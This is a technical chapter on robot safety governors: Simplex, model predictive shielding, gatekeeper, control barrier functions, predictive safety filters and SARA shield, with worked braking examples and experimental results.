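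In a dense crowd, the regions that people could reach may cover every way forward, and the robot stops. Derajić calls this the freezing robot problem. Milder versions occur with only one person. In tests described in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026), an indoor robot took longer to reach its goal when it allowed for a person's motion than when it treated the person as a stationary obstacle. Stationary obstacles are easier to pass, but the person in those tests was walking at 0.8 metres per second.

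Predicting more accurately where people will go can recover some of the space. Thumm and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's pose from camera images, and used held-out recordings to decide how large a region to draw around each predicted joint. The median volume of the regions fell from 0.686 cubic metres under the worst-case assumption of 2 metres per second to 0.090 cubic metres, but the share of joint positions outside them rose from 5 to 160 in a million. They then replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. The learned regions led to four contacts that the check had not ruled out, and the worst-case regions led to none.

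The test recordings came from one person, and Thumm and colleagues removed any movement faster than 2 metres per second, so neither figure covers sudden, very fast hand movements. A more cautious version of the learned model missed 1 position in a million, and the median volume of its regions, 0.413 cubic metres, was still smaller than that of the worst-case regions. But one in twenty of its regions exceeded 6.35 cubic metres, compared with 3.24 for the worst-case method. The arm would therefore have more room to move most of the time, but less when the model was least certain.

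## Vetoing an action and switching to a backup manoeuvre

Once a governor has a test for safe states, it needs a rule for what to do when a proposed action fails that test. The simplest rule is a strict veto, which discards the whole action and runs a backup manoeuvre. Most of the design work goes into deciding when to switch to the backup and when to return control to the planner.

### The Simplex architecture

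In the Simplex architecture, a main controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler backup controller always has a safe command ready. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to violate a safety requirement, and a switch determines which controller's command reaches the actuators. Engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch, but not the main controller, which can be a neural network, a new software release or a person.

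On F-16 fighters, the pilot is the main controller of such a system. The backup manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5g. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would take during this manoeuvre, and starts the manoeuvre if that path, plus a buffer, would meet the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

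If such a system acts too early, it takes control from pilots who would have recovered by themselves. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers do not count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery would clear the ground.

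When engineers have a formula for the safe set, the governor only has to test the state one step ahead and command the backup if that state is outside the set. This works only if the backup keeps the robot inside the set. Full braking does this for the robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared in front of a keep-clear zone, because a robot with enough room to stop still has enough room while it is stopping.

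A machine can have more than one backup. Hobbs and colleagues mention a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft that considers nine manoeuvres. A governor with several options can wait until only one safe manoeuvre is left and then use it. But if separate monitors guard separate rules, their backups can conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a no-fly boundary might cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take longer to develop and cost more.

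Some designers use a backup controller without verifying it in advance. Instead, the monitor simulates each manoeuvre the controller proposes before relying on it. If the controller fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the machine follows the last one that passed the simulation check.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this kind of simulation into a short algorithm for learned planners. It needs a model of the robot's motion, a backup policy and a terminal set, which contains states in which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still outside a keep-clear zone. At each decision, the governor takes these steps:

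1. Simulate the proposed action for one control interval.
2. If the simulated state is in the terminal set, pass the action.
3. If the simulated state breaks a constraint, veto the action.
4. Otherwise, simulate the backup for one interval and go back to step 2.
5. If the simulation has not reached the terminal set after N rounds, veto the action.

After a veto, the robot carries out the backup's command for its present state.

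This keeps the robot safe because every decision leaves it with a working backup for the next one. Suppose it has a working backup now. If the proposed action passes, the robot moves to a state from which the backup has just worked in simulation. If the action fails, the robot starts the backup it already had. A robot that starts in the terminal set, for example at rest, therefore always has a safe action available.

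The robot one metre from the zone at 1.9 metres per second can still brake in time, but not if it holds that speed for another tenth of a second. The governor therefore vetoes a proposal to hold the speed and brakes at once, stopping the robot about 10 centimetres short of the zone.

Bastani builds the backup from two parts. A recovery policy takes the robot to a state where it can stay, and an equilibrium policy holds it there. Without the recovery policy, the robot would never move, because any action that took it away from its resting state would fail the check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, can produce the recovery policy. The governor simulates this policy before every use, so nobody has to prove that it always works, and a poor one leads to more vetoes but not to unsafe actions.

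The equilibrium policy needs more care when the resting state is unstable. A walking robot standing upright is at rest, but a small push can topple it. Bastani gives the robot a simple feedback controller for balancing and calculates a region around the upright position in which this controller provably keeps the robot safe. That region serves as the terminal set.

Computing time grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, the governor can treat the check as failed and use the backup, so a slow computer reduces performance but not safety. Errors in the model are more serious, because the proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as predicted and that its sensors report obstacles correctly.

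### Gatekeeper: looking for a later switch

Model predictive shielding always simulates a switch to the backup after one interval. Gatekeeper (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) also tests later switches. It simulates the planner's intended motion for a time T_S, then the backup for a time T_B. This candidate trajectory is valid if it breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set. Gatekeeper searches for the largest valid T_S, up to a limit T_H.

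If it finds a valid candidate, the robot follows that as its new committed trajectory. Otherwise, the robot keeps following the previous committed trajectory, including the switch to the backup at its end. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes the same procedure for drones, which check each new candidate against the space they currently perceive as safe.

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives a limit on how much performance the method can lose. It assigns a penalty to each moment the robot is off the planner's trajectory. A candidate follows that trajectory exactly until the switch, so it incurs no penalty before then. Its penalty between T_S and T_H is therefore the most that a perfect optimiser could save. The governor can calculate this limit while the robot is running.

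The search is fast because it varies only one number, the switching time, whereas full trajectory optimisation has to choose the whole motion. Agrawal and Panagou applied gatekeeper to aircraft flying in formation around several no-fly zones. Gatekeeper found near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time a standard optimisation program needed.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts when both use the same model, backup and terminal set. Shielding accepts a state if the candidate with a switching time T_S of one control interval is valid. Gatekeeper also tests that candidate as long as T_H is at least one interval, so it finds either that switching time or a longer one, and the planner stays in control either way.

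The reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with its goal 3 metres ahead and a recess in the wall 9 metres behind. An obstacle that fills the corridor is 12 metres behind the robot and approaching at 3 metres per second, and the robot can travel at 1.5 metres per second. Its backup manoeuvre is to return to the recess unless it has already reached the goal. The robot is safe in either place.

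If the robot turns back after one interval, it meets the obstacle about 5 metres short of the recess. Shielding therefore vetoes the planner's command to drive on, even though the robot could reach the goal in about two seconds. Gatekeeper also tests switching to the backup manoeuvre after two seconds, finds this valid and lets the robot continue. In practice, shielding would have turned the robot back earlier, while it could still reach the recess.

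### The corridor and highway simulations

Kim and colleagues simulated a corridor of this kind and a motorway. They compared gatekeeper with model predictive shielding and with backup control barrier functions (Backup CBF), which correct the planner's command instead of replacing it. All three used the same backup manoeuvres. The table gives averages over five trials per task, with random starting conditions for the robot or car.

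| Task | Governor | Planner's command unchanged | Average T_S | Reached the goal | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Corridor | Shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | No | 1.31 ms |
| Corridor | Backup CBF | 28.8% | – | No | 10.33 ms |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | Yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | Yes | 2.64 ms |
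| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | – | Yes | 27.90 ms |

In the corridor, shielding and Backup CBF sent the robot back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the recess while the obstacle passed once, then drove to the goal.

On the highway, the car's own lane was clear, and its backup manoeuvre was to cross the next lane into an empty one beyond it. Another vehicle in the next lane would block that manoeuvre later, so shielding made the car change lanes while the way was still open, even though it did not need to leave its lane. Gatekeeper could verify that the car would be able to change lanes later, so it let the car drive straight on.

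Gatekeeper's extra computing time depends on how soon it finds a valid candidate. It starts with the longest switching time and works down, so it finishes quickly when the way is clear. Testing all the candidates in parallel takes much less time. With this method, gatekeeper took 1.30 milliseconds per decision in the corridor, about the same as shielding, and 2.97 milliseconds on the highway.

The corridor result depends on knowing how the obstacle will move. Gatekeeper simulated up to 10 seconds of the planner's motion and 12 seconds of the backup, so it needed predictions of the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. The simulated obstacle was easy to predict because it crossed the corridor at a steady 3 metres per second and then started again from the same end. But a person who may walk in any direction at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within about 35 metres after 22 seconds.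 If the governor had to treat that whole area as occupied, few long candidates would pass, and gatekeeper would behave much like shielding.

The choice of backup also affects how many of the planner's commands shielding accepts. In the corridor, the backup always headed for the recess unless the robot was already at the goal. Shielding would have accepted more commands with a backup that chose whichever refuge it could reach safely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods depend on the quality of the backup and the accuracy of the model, and that gatekeeper does little better than shielding if T_H is too short or the switching times it tests are too far apart. Panagou, who helped to develop gatekeeper, also co-wrote the comparison. The proof that gatekeeper accepts at least as many states is independent of the simulations, but the estimated size of its advantage comes from them.

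### When the planner gets control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between latched and unlatched governors. An unlatched governor returns control to the planner as soon as a proposed action passes the check. A latched governor continues with the backup until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the robot reaching a particular position, or an operator approving the restart. The F-16 system is temporarily latched and holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

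Model predictive shielding is unlatched, so the learned policy can take over again as soon as its next action is safe. Bastani gives the example of a running robot that has to slow down but does not have to stop completely before the learned policy resumes. This saves time, but near the edge of the safe set it can make the governor switch rapidly between the learned policy and the backup, which engineers call chatter.

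The robot that had to brake at 1.9 metres per second shows how chatter begins. Suppose its planner always proposes to hold the current speed, and the governor checks every tenth of a second. The robot brakes for half a second, which leaves it 0.30 metres from the zone at 0.9 metres per second. It can continue at that speed for one more interval and still stop in time, so the governor returns control to the planner. A tenth of a second later, the check fails and the governor brakes again. The robot stops less than a centimetre from the zone. A latched governor would have kept the brakes on until the robot stopped, about 10 centimetres from the zone.

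The switching ends when the robot stops in front of a fixed zone, but behind a slowly moving cart it could continue for as long as the planner commands a higher speed than the cart's. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

One remedy is hysteresis, where the governor requires a larger safety margin to return control to the planner than to let the planner keep it. The backup must be able to achieve this larger margin. In the example, the distance to spare stays at about 10 centimetres while the robot brakes. If the governor required 20 centimetres before returning control, the robot would stop in front of the zone and stay there, and the planner could not back it away. Another remedy is to blend the planner's and the backup's commands gradually as the robot nears the edge of the safe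 set, but then the governor no longer strictly chooses one or the other.

Latching makes more sense when a veto may be a sign of a fault. If the planner's computer has failed, its next command may pass the check only by chance. Some latched systems therefore require a human operator to supervise a reset before the main controller can take over again.

### A robot arm that always has a stop ready

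SARA shield, the governor that surrounds each part of a person's body with a growing capsule, applies the veto to robot arms. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a version in which the arm must stop completely before a person can touch it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this rule, allowing the arm to be moving when it touches someone if it has too little energy to cause injury.

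The governor repeats the following steps in every control cycle:

1. Take the next step of the planned motion and add a braking manoeuvre that follows the same path to a standstill.
2. Divide this trajectory into short intervals and, for each one, calculate the space that every part of the arm and of the person could occupy.
3. Where these spaces overlap, determine whether the arm could trap the body part or only push it away.
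4. Compare the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If every interval passes, take the planned step. Otherwise, follow the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The safety argument is the same as for shielding. The arm starts at rest, and the governor allows a new step only after checking the stop that would follow. Thumm and colleagues also found an advantage in checking more often than the planner makes decisions. They convert each of the planner's actions into a goal, which the arm pursues over many control cycles with a new check in each. The governor can then interrupt an action partway through rather than reject all of it in advance. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report in *SaRA* that predicting the space a person could occupy takes a few microseconds, which is fast enough to repeat in every cycle.

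The permitted speed depends heavily on the type of contact. For a tool with a sharp edge, the energy limit at a person's hand is 0.02 joules if the arm could trap the hand and 0.375 joules if the hand can move away. In one of the experiments, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact. From E = ½mv², these limits correspond to about 0.10 and 0.42 metres per second. At the industrial standard's reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, the same arm would have 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit when the hand could be trapped.

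A governor that cannot rule out trapping must apply the lower limit everywhere. SARA shield rules out trapping if the person cannot reach any surface that the arm could press them against, or if the gap between the arm and the surface is wider than the body part. It also rules out trapping if every point on the part of the arm that could trap them is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because the arm can rotate so that this point moves away while another moves towards the surface.

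To measure how much these checks limit the arm's motion, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people who each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then replayed the 30 recordings in simulation while the arm moved objects across the same table. The next table shows how much of its planned motion the arm completed with a blunt tool under each rule, compared with an arm without a governor.

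| Rule | Motion completed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| Limit speed to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 0.22 ms |
| SARA shield, assuming every contact could trap someone | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
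| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

The people in the recordings had no moving arm to react to, so Thumm and colleagues also ran a test with a person working beside a real arm. The governor checked the motion about 167 times a second. With SARA shield, the arm completed 93.7% of the motion it would have made without a governor, compared with 55.9% under the older rule of stopping before any contact. The older rule often stopped the arm completely until the person moved away, while SARA shield usually only slowed it, because the arm could resume its planned motion as soon as its energy was low enough.

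To test collisions that trap a person, Thumm and colleagues replaced the person with a force sensor that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. These tests covered the initial impact. To limit the force of continued clamping, the arm needed a separate reaction, which used a force sensor and took up to 100 milliseconds.

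To test contacts in which the person can move away, Thumm and colleagues had the arm strike a pendulum and used the height of its swing to measure how much energy it received. That energy was always below the limit, and well below it at higher speeds. They suggest that the impacts may have been less elastic than they assumed, in which case some energy was lost in the impact and the swing height understates how much the arm was carrying.

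The guarantee also assumes that nobody pushes themselves into the arm hard enough to be hurt, and that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, although ISO 13855 uses 2.0 for a reaching hand. The governor also needs the position of each body part, within a known error and delay. In these experiments, a motion-tracking system supplied the positions.

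## Correcting an action instead of refusing it

A correcting governor replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one instead of vetoing it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this intervenes more smoothly and gradually than switching to a backup.

### The barrier condition

In every control cycle, the governor solves a small optimisation problem. It chooses u′ to minimise

‖u′ − u‖²

subject to

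ḣ(x, u′) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 and u′ ∈ U.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a robot driving towards a person |
|---|---|---|
| x | The state | The distance d to the person |
| u | The proposed action | The speed the planner asks for |
| u′ | The action the robot carries out | The speed the wheels receive |
| U | All actions the actuators can produce | The speeds within the motors' range |
| h(x) | A function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside | d − 0.5, if the robot must stay 0.5 m away |
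| ḣ(x, u′) | The rate at which h changes under u′ | −u′, if the person stands still |
| α | An increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant times h | 2h, with the constant in units of 1 per second |

The first inequality is the barrier condition. On the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and the robot may not go any further out. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a rule applied only on the edge would be impractical, because the edge has no thickness. The α term extends the rule inwards, allowing h to fall faster the further the robot is from the edge. If α is a constant times h, h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero. A large constant lets the robot approach quickly and brake late, while a small one slows it early and gently.

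In most robot models, ḣ depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and which has only one best answer.

### A robot in front of a person

Suppose the robot is 1.0 metre from a person who is standing still, and must keep 0.5 metres away. Then h is 0.5, and with a constant of 2 per second the condition is −u′ + 2 × 0.5 ≥ 0, so the robot may approach at no more than 1.0 metre per second. The governor reduces a request for 1.5 metres per second to 1.0, and leaves a request for 0.8 or any request to back away unchanged. The approach speed limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 0.75 metres, and to zero at 0.5 metres.

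If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap closes at u′ + 1.6. The condition becomes u′ ≤ −0.6, so the robot has to retreat.

On an open floor, the correction changes only the part of the velocity directed at the person. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second towards someone standing still and 0.5 sideways, the governor reduces the forward speed to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.5. With a single constraint, the governor can calculate the correction with a short formula instead of a solver.

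*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes about the simplest use of this on a working machine. Each positioning joint has one barrier for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. The barrier caps the joint's speed towards the limit at the remaining distance multiplied by a constant of 5 per second, so a joint 0.1 radians away can move towards the limit at no more than 0.5 radians per second. Because each barrier involves only one joint, each joint's correction is a separate one-line calculation that runs as fast as the motor controllers do.

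### When the brakes are too weak

The example assumed that the robot can change speed instantly, but a real robot must brake to follow a falling speed cap. The cap is αh, where α is the constant, and h shrinks at the robot's speed v. The cap therefore falls at a rate of αv, and the robot must decelerate at that rate to stay on it.

For example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second, 1.0 metre from the limit and so 1.5 metres from the person, is exactly at the cap. To stay within the cap as it approaches, it must brake at 2 × 2 = 4 metres per second squared. If the brakes deliver at most 2.5, then a tenth of a second later the cap is 1.63 metres per second and the robot is still travelling at 1.75. No available action satisfies the condition, so the optimisation has no solution.

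This robot could still stop in time, because full braking would take 0.8 metres. But the same formula allows a speed of 3 metres per second at 1.5 metres from the limit, where stopping takes 1.8 metres. Even with full braking from that point, the robot would cross the limit at about 1.2 metres per second, although every earlier command had satisfied the barrier condition.

The problem is the choice of h. The formula d − 0.5 describes the constraint set but does not account for braking. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) explains that h is a valid control barrier function only if every state in the set it describes has at least one action that satisfies the condition and is within the actuators' limits. A plain distance formula may well fail that test.

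For a robot this simple, the braking-distance function that tests whether it can still stop also works as a barrier. With D as the distance to the limit and u′ as the commanded acceleration instead of the speed,

h = D − v²/(2a) and ḣ = −v − vu′/a.

Full braking, u′ = −a, makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h is not negative. The robot therefore always has a permitted action. One metre from the limit at 2 metres per second, h is 0.2, and the condition requires braking at 2.0 metres per second squared or harder, which is within the brakes' capacity.

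A pure distance formula has a second weakness when the command is an acceleration. The rate at which the distance changes depends on the present speed, which a new acceleration cannot alter instantly. The action then drops out of the condition altogether, and Hobbs and colleagues note that even unlimited acceleration would not help. The usual fix is to differentiate twice. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, uses the condition

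ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

for a drone flying past round obstacles. In simulation, the uncorrected drone came up to 1.59 metres inside the required clearance, while the corrected one skimmed its edge. The proof assumes that the optimisation always has a solution, though, and Rahmadiansah found that too little acceleration can take the solution away.

### Backup control barrier functions

For a car on ice or a walking robot, nobody may be able to write down a valid h. Backup CBF constructs one from a manoeuvre. The designer supplies a backup controller that respects the actuator limits, and a backup set, which is the same thing as the terminal set in shielding. In each cycle the governor then takes these steps:

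1. Simulate the backup controller from the present state for a time T.
2. Measure the safety margin at a series of points along the simulated path, and check how far inside the backup set the path ends.
3. Calculate how a small change in the present state would shift each of those points.
4. Use the result to write a barrier condition for every point, in terms of the present action.
5. Find the action closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies all of these conditions.

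The smallest margin along the path replaces h. For the braking robot, this is the distance left when it stops, D − v²/(2a), so the simulation gives the same value as the formula without anyone having to derive the formula. With a suitable α, the optimisation has a solution even under actuator limits. The robot need not carry out the backup manoeuvre, because, as Kim and colleagues explain, it only supplies the conditions.

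Finding the backup set and its controller is the difficult part. Gacsi and colleagues observe that earlier designers mostly relied on physical intuition and did not always verify that the controller keeps the robot in the set. They propose a systematic method and apply it to a simulated car braking with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip. Braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows would turn the car, while braking both sides equally would lengthen the stop. Their governor lets the car rotate slightly, within fixed bounds, so that it can use the extra grip on one side. The method needs an operating point at which the brakes are not already at their limit, so it works only if the driver turns the steering wheel slowly.

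Backup CBF is also only as cautious as the backup manoeuvre the designer picked, which is why it changed so many of the planner's commands in the corridor and highway simulations. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reduces this caution by using a second controller to enlarge the permitted region. A simulated drone could then fly much further from its backup set and closer to its goal.

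### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter has no fixed manoeuvre and plans a new escape in every cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the idea for robots that learn by trial and error. In the version that Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, set out, the governor chooses a sequence of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that minimises ‖u₀ − u‖² under these conditions:

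- each predicted state follows from the previous one according to the model, x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i);
- every predicted state keeps the constraints, and every action is within the actuators' limits;
- the last state, x_N, lies in a terminal set, as in shielding.

The robot carries out u₀ and then plans again. Only this first action has to resemble the planner's proposal. The later actions are a backup that the robot will probably never use. If the model is accurate, a new plan always exists, because the governor can take the old plan, drop the completed step and add one step of the terminal set's controller at the end.

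A predictive filter can adjust every action in the plan, whereas gatekeeper varies only the switching time, so the filter can find a swerve that nobody programmed. But the plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. If the robot must be stationary to be in that set, and it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, a half-second plan rules out every speed above 1.25 metres per second, even in an empty hall.

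### Computation, foresight and models

| | Barrier with a formula | Backup CBF | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prepare in advance | A valid h | A backup controller and backup set | A terminal set and its controller |
| To compute in each cycle | A small quadratic program | A simulation and a larger quadratic program | A whole trajectory |
| Foresight | Whatever h contains | One manoeuvre | Any manoeuvre that fits in the plan |
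| The model must be accurate | At the present state, and when deriving h | Over the backup manoeuvre | Over the whole plan |

Barrier conditions can be enforced on very fast machinery. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, applied one to an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the calculation never took more than about 28 microseconds. Planning a trajectory for a nonlinear robot is harder, and the solver may find a plan that is only locally optimal. Such a plan still satisfies the constraints, but may depart from the proposed action more than necessary.

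The barrier condition checks only one moment at a time, so it does not account for what happens later. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying a barrier condition to an entire predicted trajectory. Over 100 trials, this method reached the goal more often than a conventional predictive controller and two barrier filters, with no safety violations and the least computing time. It still requires a known backup safe set.

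In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation that is allowed to violate the constraints, with a penalty for doing so. This optimisation always has a solution and steers the robot back to states where the original filter works.

At the other extreme, a governor can work without a model of the machine. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network through trial and error in a racing simulator to estimate how safe each action is in each state, and used its output as the barrier. In a test with 83 human drivers, people felt more in control and more comfortable with this governor than with one that took over at the last possible moment, and it was at least as robust. However, safety now depends on how well the network has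 learned.

### When no action satisfies every rule

Two barriers that are each valid can conflict. Suppose one person stands in front of the robot, with 0.2 metres to spare beyond the required distance, and another walks up behind it at 1.6 metres per second, with 0.5 metres to spare. With a constant of 2 per second, the first barrier limits the robot's forward speed to 0.4 metres per second, but the second requires at least 0.6.

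A common fix is to add slack variables, which let the governor break a condition by some amount in exchange for a penalty. With equal penalties on the squares of the two amounts, the robot in the example would drive forward at 0.5 metres per second and break both conditions by 0.1. The optimisation now has an answer, but it no longer guarantees either distance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) recommends slack for robots with few joints. The humanoid in that study did not need it, because its upper body had many ways to do the same task.

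Another option is to rank the rules. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that handles the most critical boundary first, as a pilot would. They also advise keeping a backup controller ready for any cycle in which the optimisation finds no solution, so a correcting governor often needs a vetoing one as a fallback.

### Standing still in front of an obstacle

If the robot's goal lies directly behind a person, the planner keeps commanding motion straight ahead. The governor removes more of this motion as the gap closes, and the command has no sideways component to carry the robot round the person. The robot stops half a metre away and stays there. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) calls these stopping points "undesirable equilibria". Near a hollow obstacle, a robot that avoids them may instead circle close to the boundary and never get away.

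Planning ahead doesn't necessarily help the robot reach its goal, because the governor is designed to stay close to the planner's proposal instead. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car with four parking spaces to choose from and a wall blocking the side its learned policy preferred. A predictive filter that looked two seconds ahead but followed only the policy's favourite plan kept the car safe, but the car didn't reach a space in any of 50 runs. Jun and Joa's own filter, which requires a planner that offers alternatives, compares each possible trajectory with all four of the policy's plans at once. In 100 runs with this filter, half with the wall and half without, the car parked 99 times and never collided.

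### A humanoid at a switch panel

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier governor on a real Unitree G1 humanoid standing in front of two wall-mounted switches. A person in a virtual-reality headset acted as the planner by moving the robot's arms. A rigid tool on the right wrist could touch the chosen switch but had to stay at least 50 millimetres away from a box around the other. The robot's head camera measured the scene once, before the arms moved. The governor then applied barrier conditions to all eight corners of the tool and corrected the speeds of 14 arm joints, about 50 times a second.

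In each of 12 attempts, the operator first tried to operate the chosen switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong one. The tool never touched the wrong switch. It operated the right one ten times, and the operator blamed the two failures on the arm's reach. The commanded gap never fell below 50 millimetres, but the smallest measured gap was 49.04 millimetres because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. The optimisation took about half a millisecond on average.

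The governor changed 8.45% of the commands when the robot stood in one position and 26.78% when it stood in the other, where the tool started 12 centimetres from the wrong switch's box instead of 28. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the hardware attempts without the governor, so nobody knows how many wrong contacts it prevented. The switches also carried no current.

The barrier conditions could stop the tool at the boundary but not move it away again, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that returns the arm to its starting pose if the operator keeps pushing. The rule worked in 11 of 12 attempts. In the other, the tool slipped past the edge of the box into a position where the software could not construct the barrier conditions. The governor then held the arm still, so the same calculation failed in every cycle until the operator ordered a manual return 61 seconds later.

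### Moving into something the rules left out

A correction produces a motion that the planner never proposed, and the governor checks it only against the constraints on its list. When the robot commanded to move at 1.5 metres per second forwards and 0.5 sideways nears the person, the governor cuts its forward speed to almost nothing but leaves its sideways speed. The robot then slides along the boundary into space it would otherwise have driven past. If a shelf stands there and no constraint covers it, the governor will steer the robot into the shelf. Parma and colleagues' corridor around the planned path guards against this.

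Permissions can be too broad in the same way. In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues had the humanoid press a button with its index finger. Once pressing began, one version of the governor lifted every restriction on touching the button and the guard around it. In all three runs designed to test this, the middle finger pressed on the guard, with a force of up to 9.35 newtons. The full version allowed only the index fingertip to touch the button and limited the direction in which the fingertip could move. With this version, the robot completed all nine runs without a forbidden contact, compared with five of nine without a governor.

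A third version kept the fingertip rule but dropped the limits on direction. In two of its runs, the optimisation had no solution for more than 900 cycles, and the arm froze before pressing the button. Liu and colleagues suspect that the finger had drifted off-centre, to a position where it could not satisfy all the remaining rules at once. In the full version, the limits on direction prevented this by keeping the finger away from that position.

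## Sensing errors, delay and false alarms

A governor checks each proposed action against an estimate of the state of the world, which software assembles from sensor readings and stored data. It can therefore guarantee that the robot will keep its constraints only if the true state lies within a stated error of the estimate and the readings are no older than a stated age. The proofs for shielding, gatekeeper and barrier conditions all rely on these assumptions, which have to be checked by measurement.

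### Where the estimate comes from

| Input | Usual source | Typical age | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's joint angles or wheel speeds | Encoders on the motors | Milliseconds | A wheel slips |
| The robot's position in the building | Laser scans matched to a map | Tens of milliseconds | Two aisles look alike |
| People's positions | Scanners or cameras | Up to most of a second | Something hides the person, or the software fails to recognise them |
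| Walls, racks and fixed zones | A stored map | Hours to months | Somebody has moved something |

The age of a sensor reading matters because things keep moving after it is taken. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, David Bricher and Andreas Müller measured the delays for a robot arm that slows down when a camera detects somebody nearby. Reading the arm's joint angles took 3 milliseconds on average, during which the arm can travel about 5 millimetres at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second. Detecting a person in the picture and slowing the arm took up to 812 milliseconds with the slowest software. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.30 metres in that time.

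The delay is longest when a person steps into view just after the camera takes a picture. The computer must finish processing that picture, which doesn't show the person, before it can start on the next one. The worst-case delay can therefore be almost twice the normal processing time.

A governor can allow for the delay since a person's position was measured by time-stamping each reading and enlarging the region around the person by 1.6 metres for every second that passes. If the camera fails, the region keeps growing until the robot has to stop. This method doesn't work for a stored map, because there is no limit on how far a forklift may have moved a pallet since the last survey. Stored maps are best used only for things that cannot move, such as walls.

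### The blind corner

In Or's warehouse aisle, a robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop and has only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, which is the estimated clearance minus an allowance for error. If the estimate is 1.1 metres and could be wrong by 0.3, a governor that used the estimate alone would pass the command, because the robot would appear to have 0.15 metres to spare.

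Or's general version of the check tests the action in every state that the evidence allows:

max c_k(a, s) ≤ 0, over all states s in U and all constraints k.

In this formula, a is the proposed action, U is the set of states consistent with the evidence, and c_k is the amount by which the action would break constraint k, so a positive value is a violation. If the view is poor or the data are old, U grows and fewer actions pass. The formula does not include the planner's confidence, so whether the planner gives its command a probability of 60% or 99.9%, the governor must refuse it or reduce the speed to 1.04 metres per second, at which the robot can just stop within 0.8 metres.

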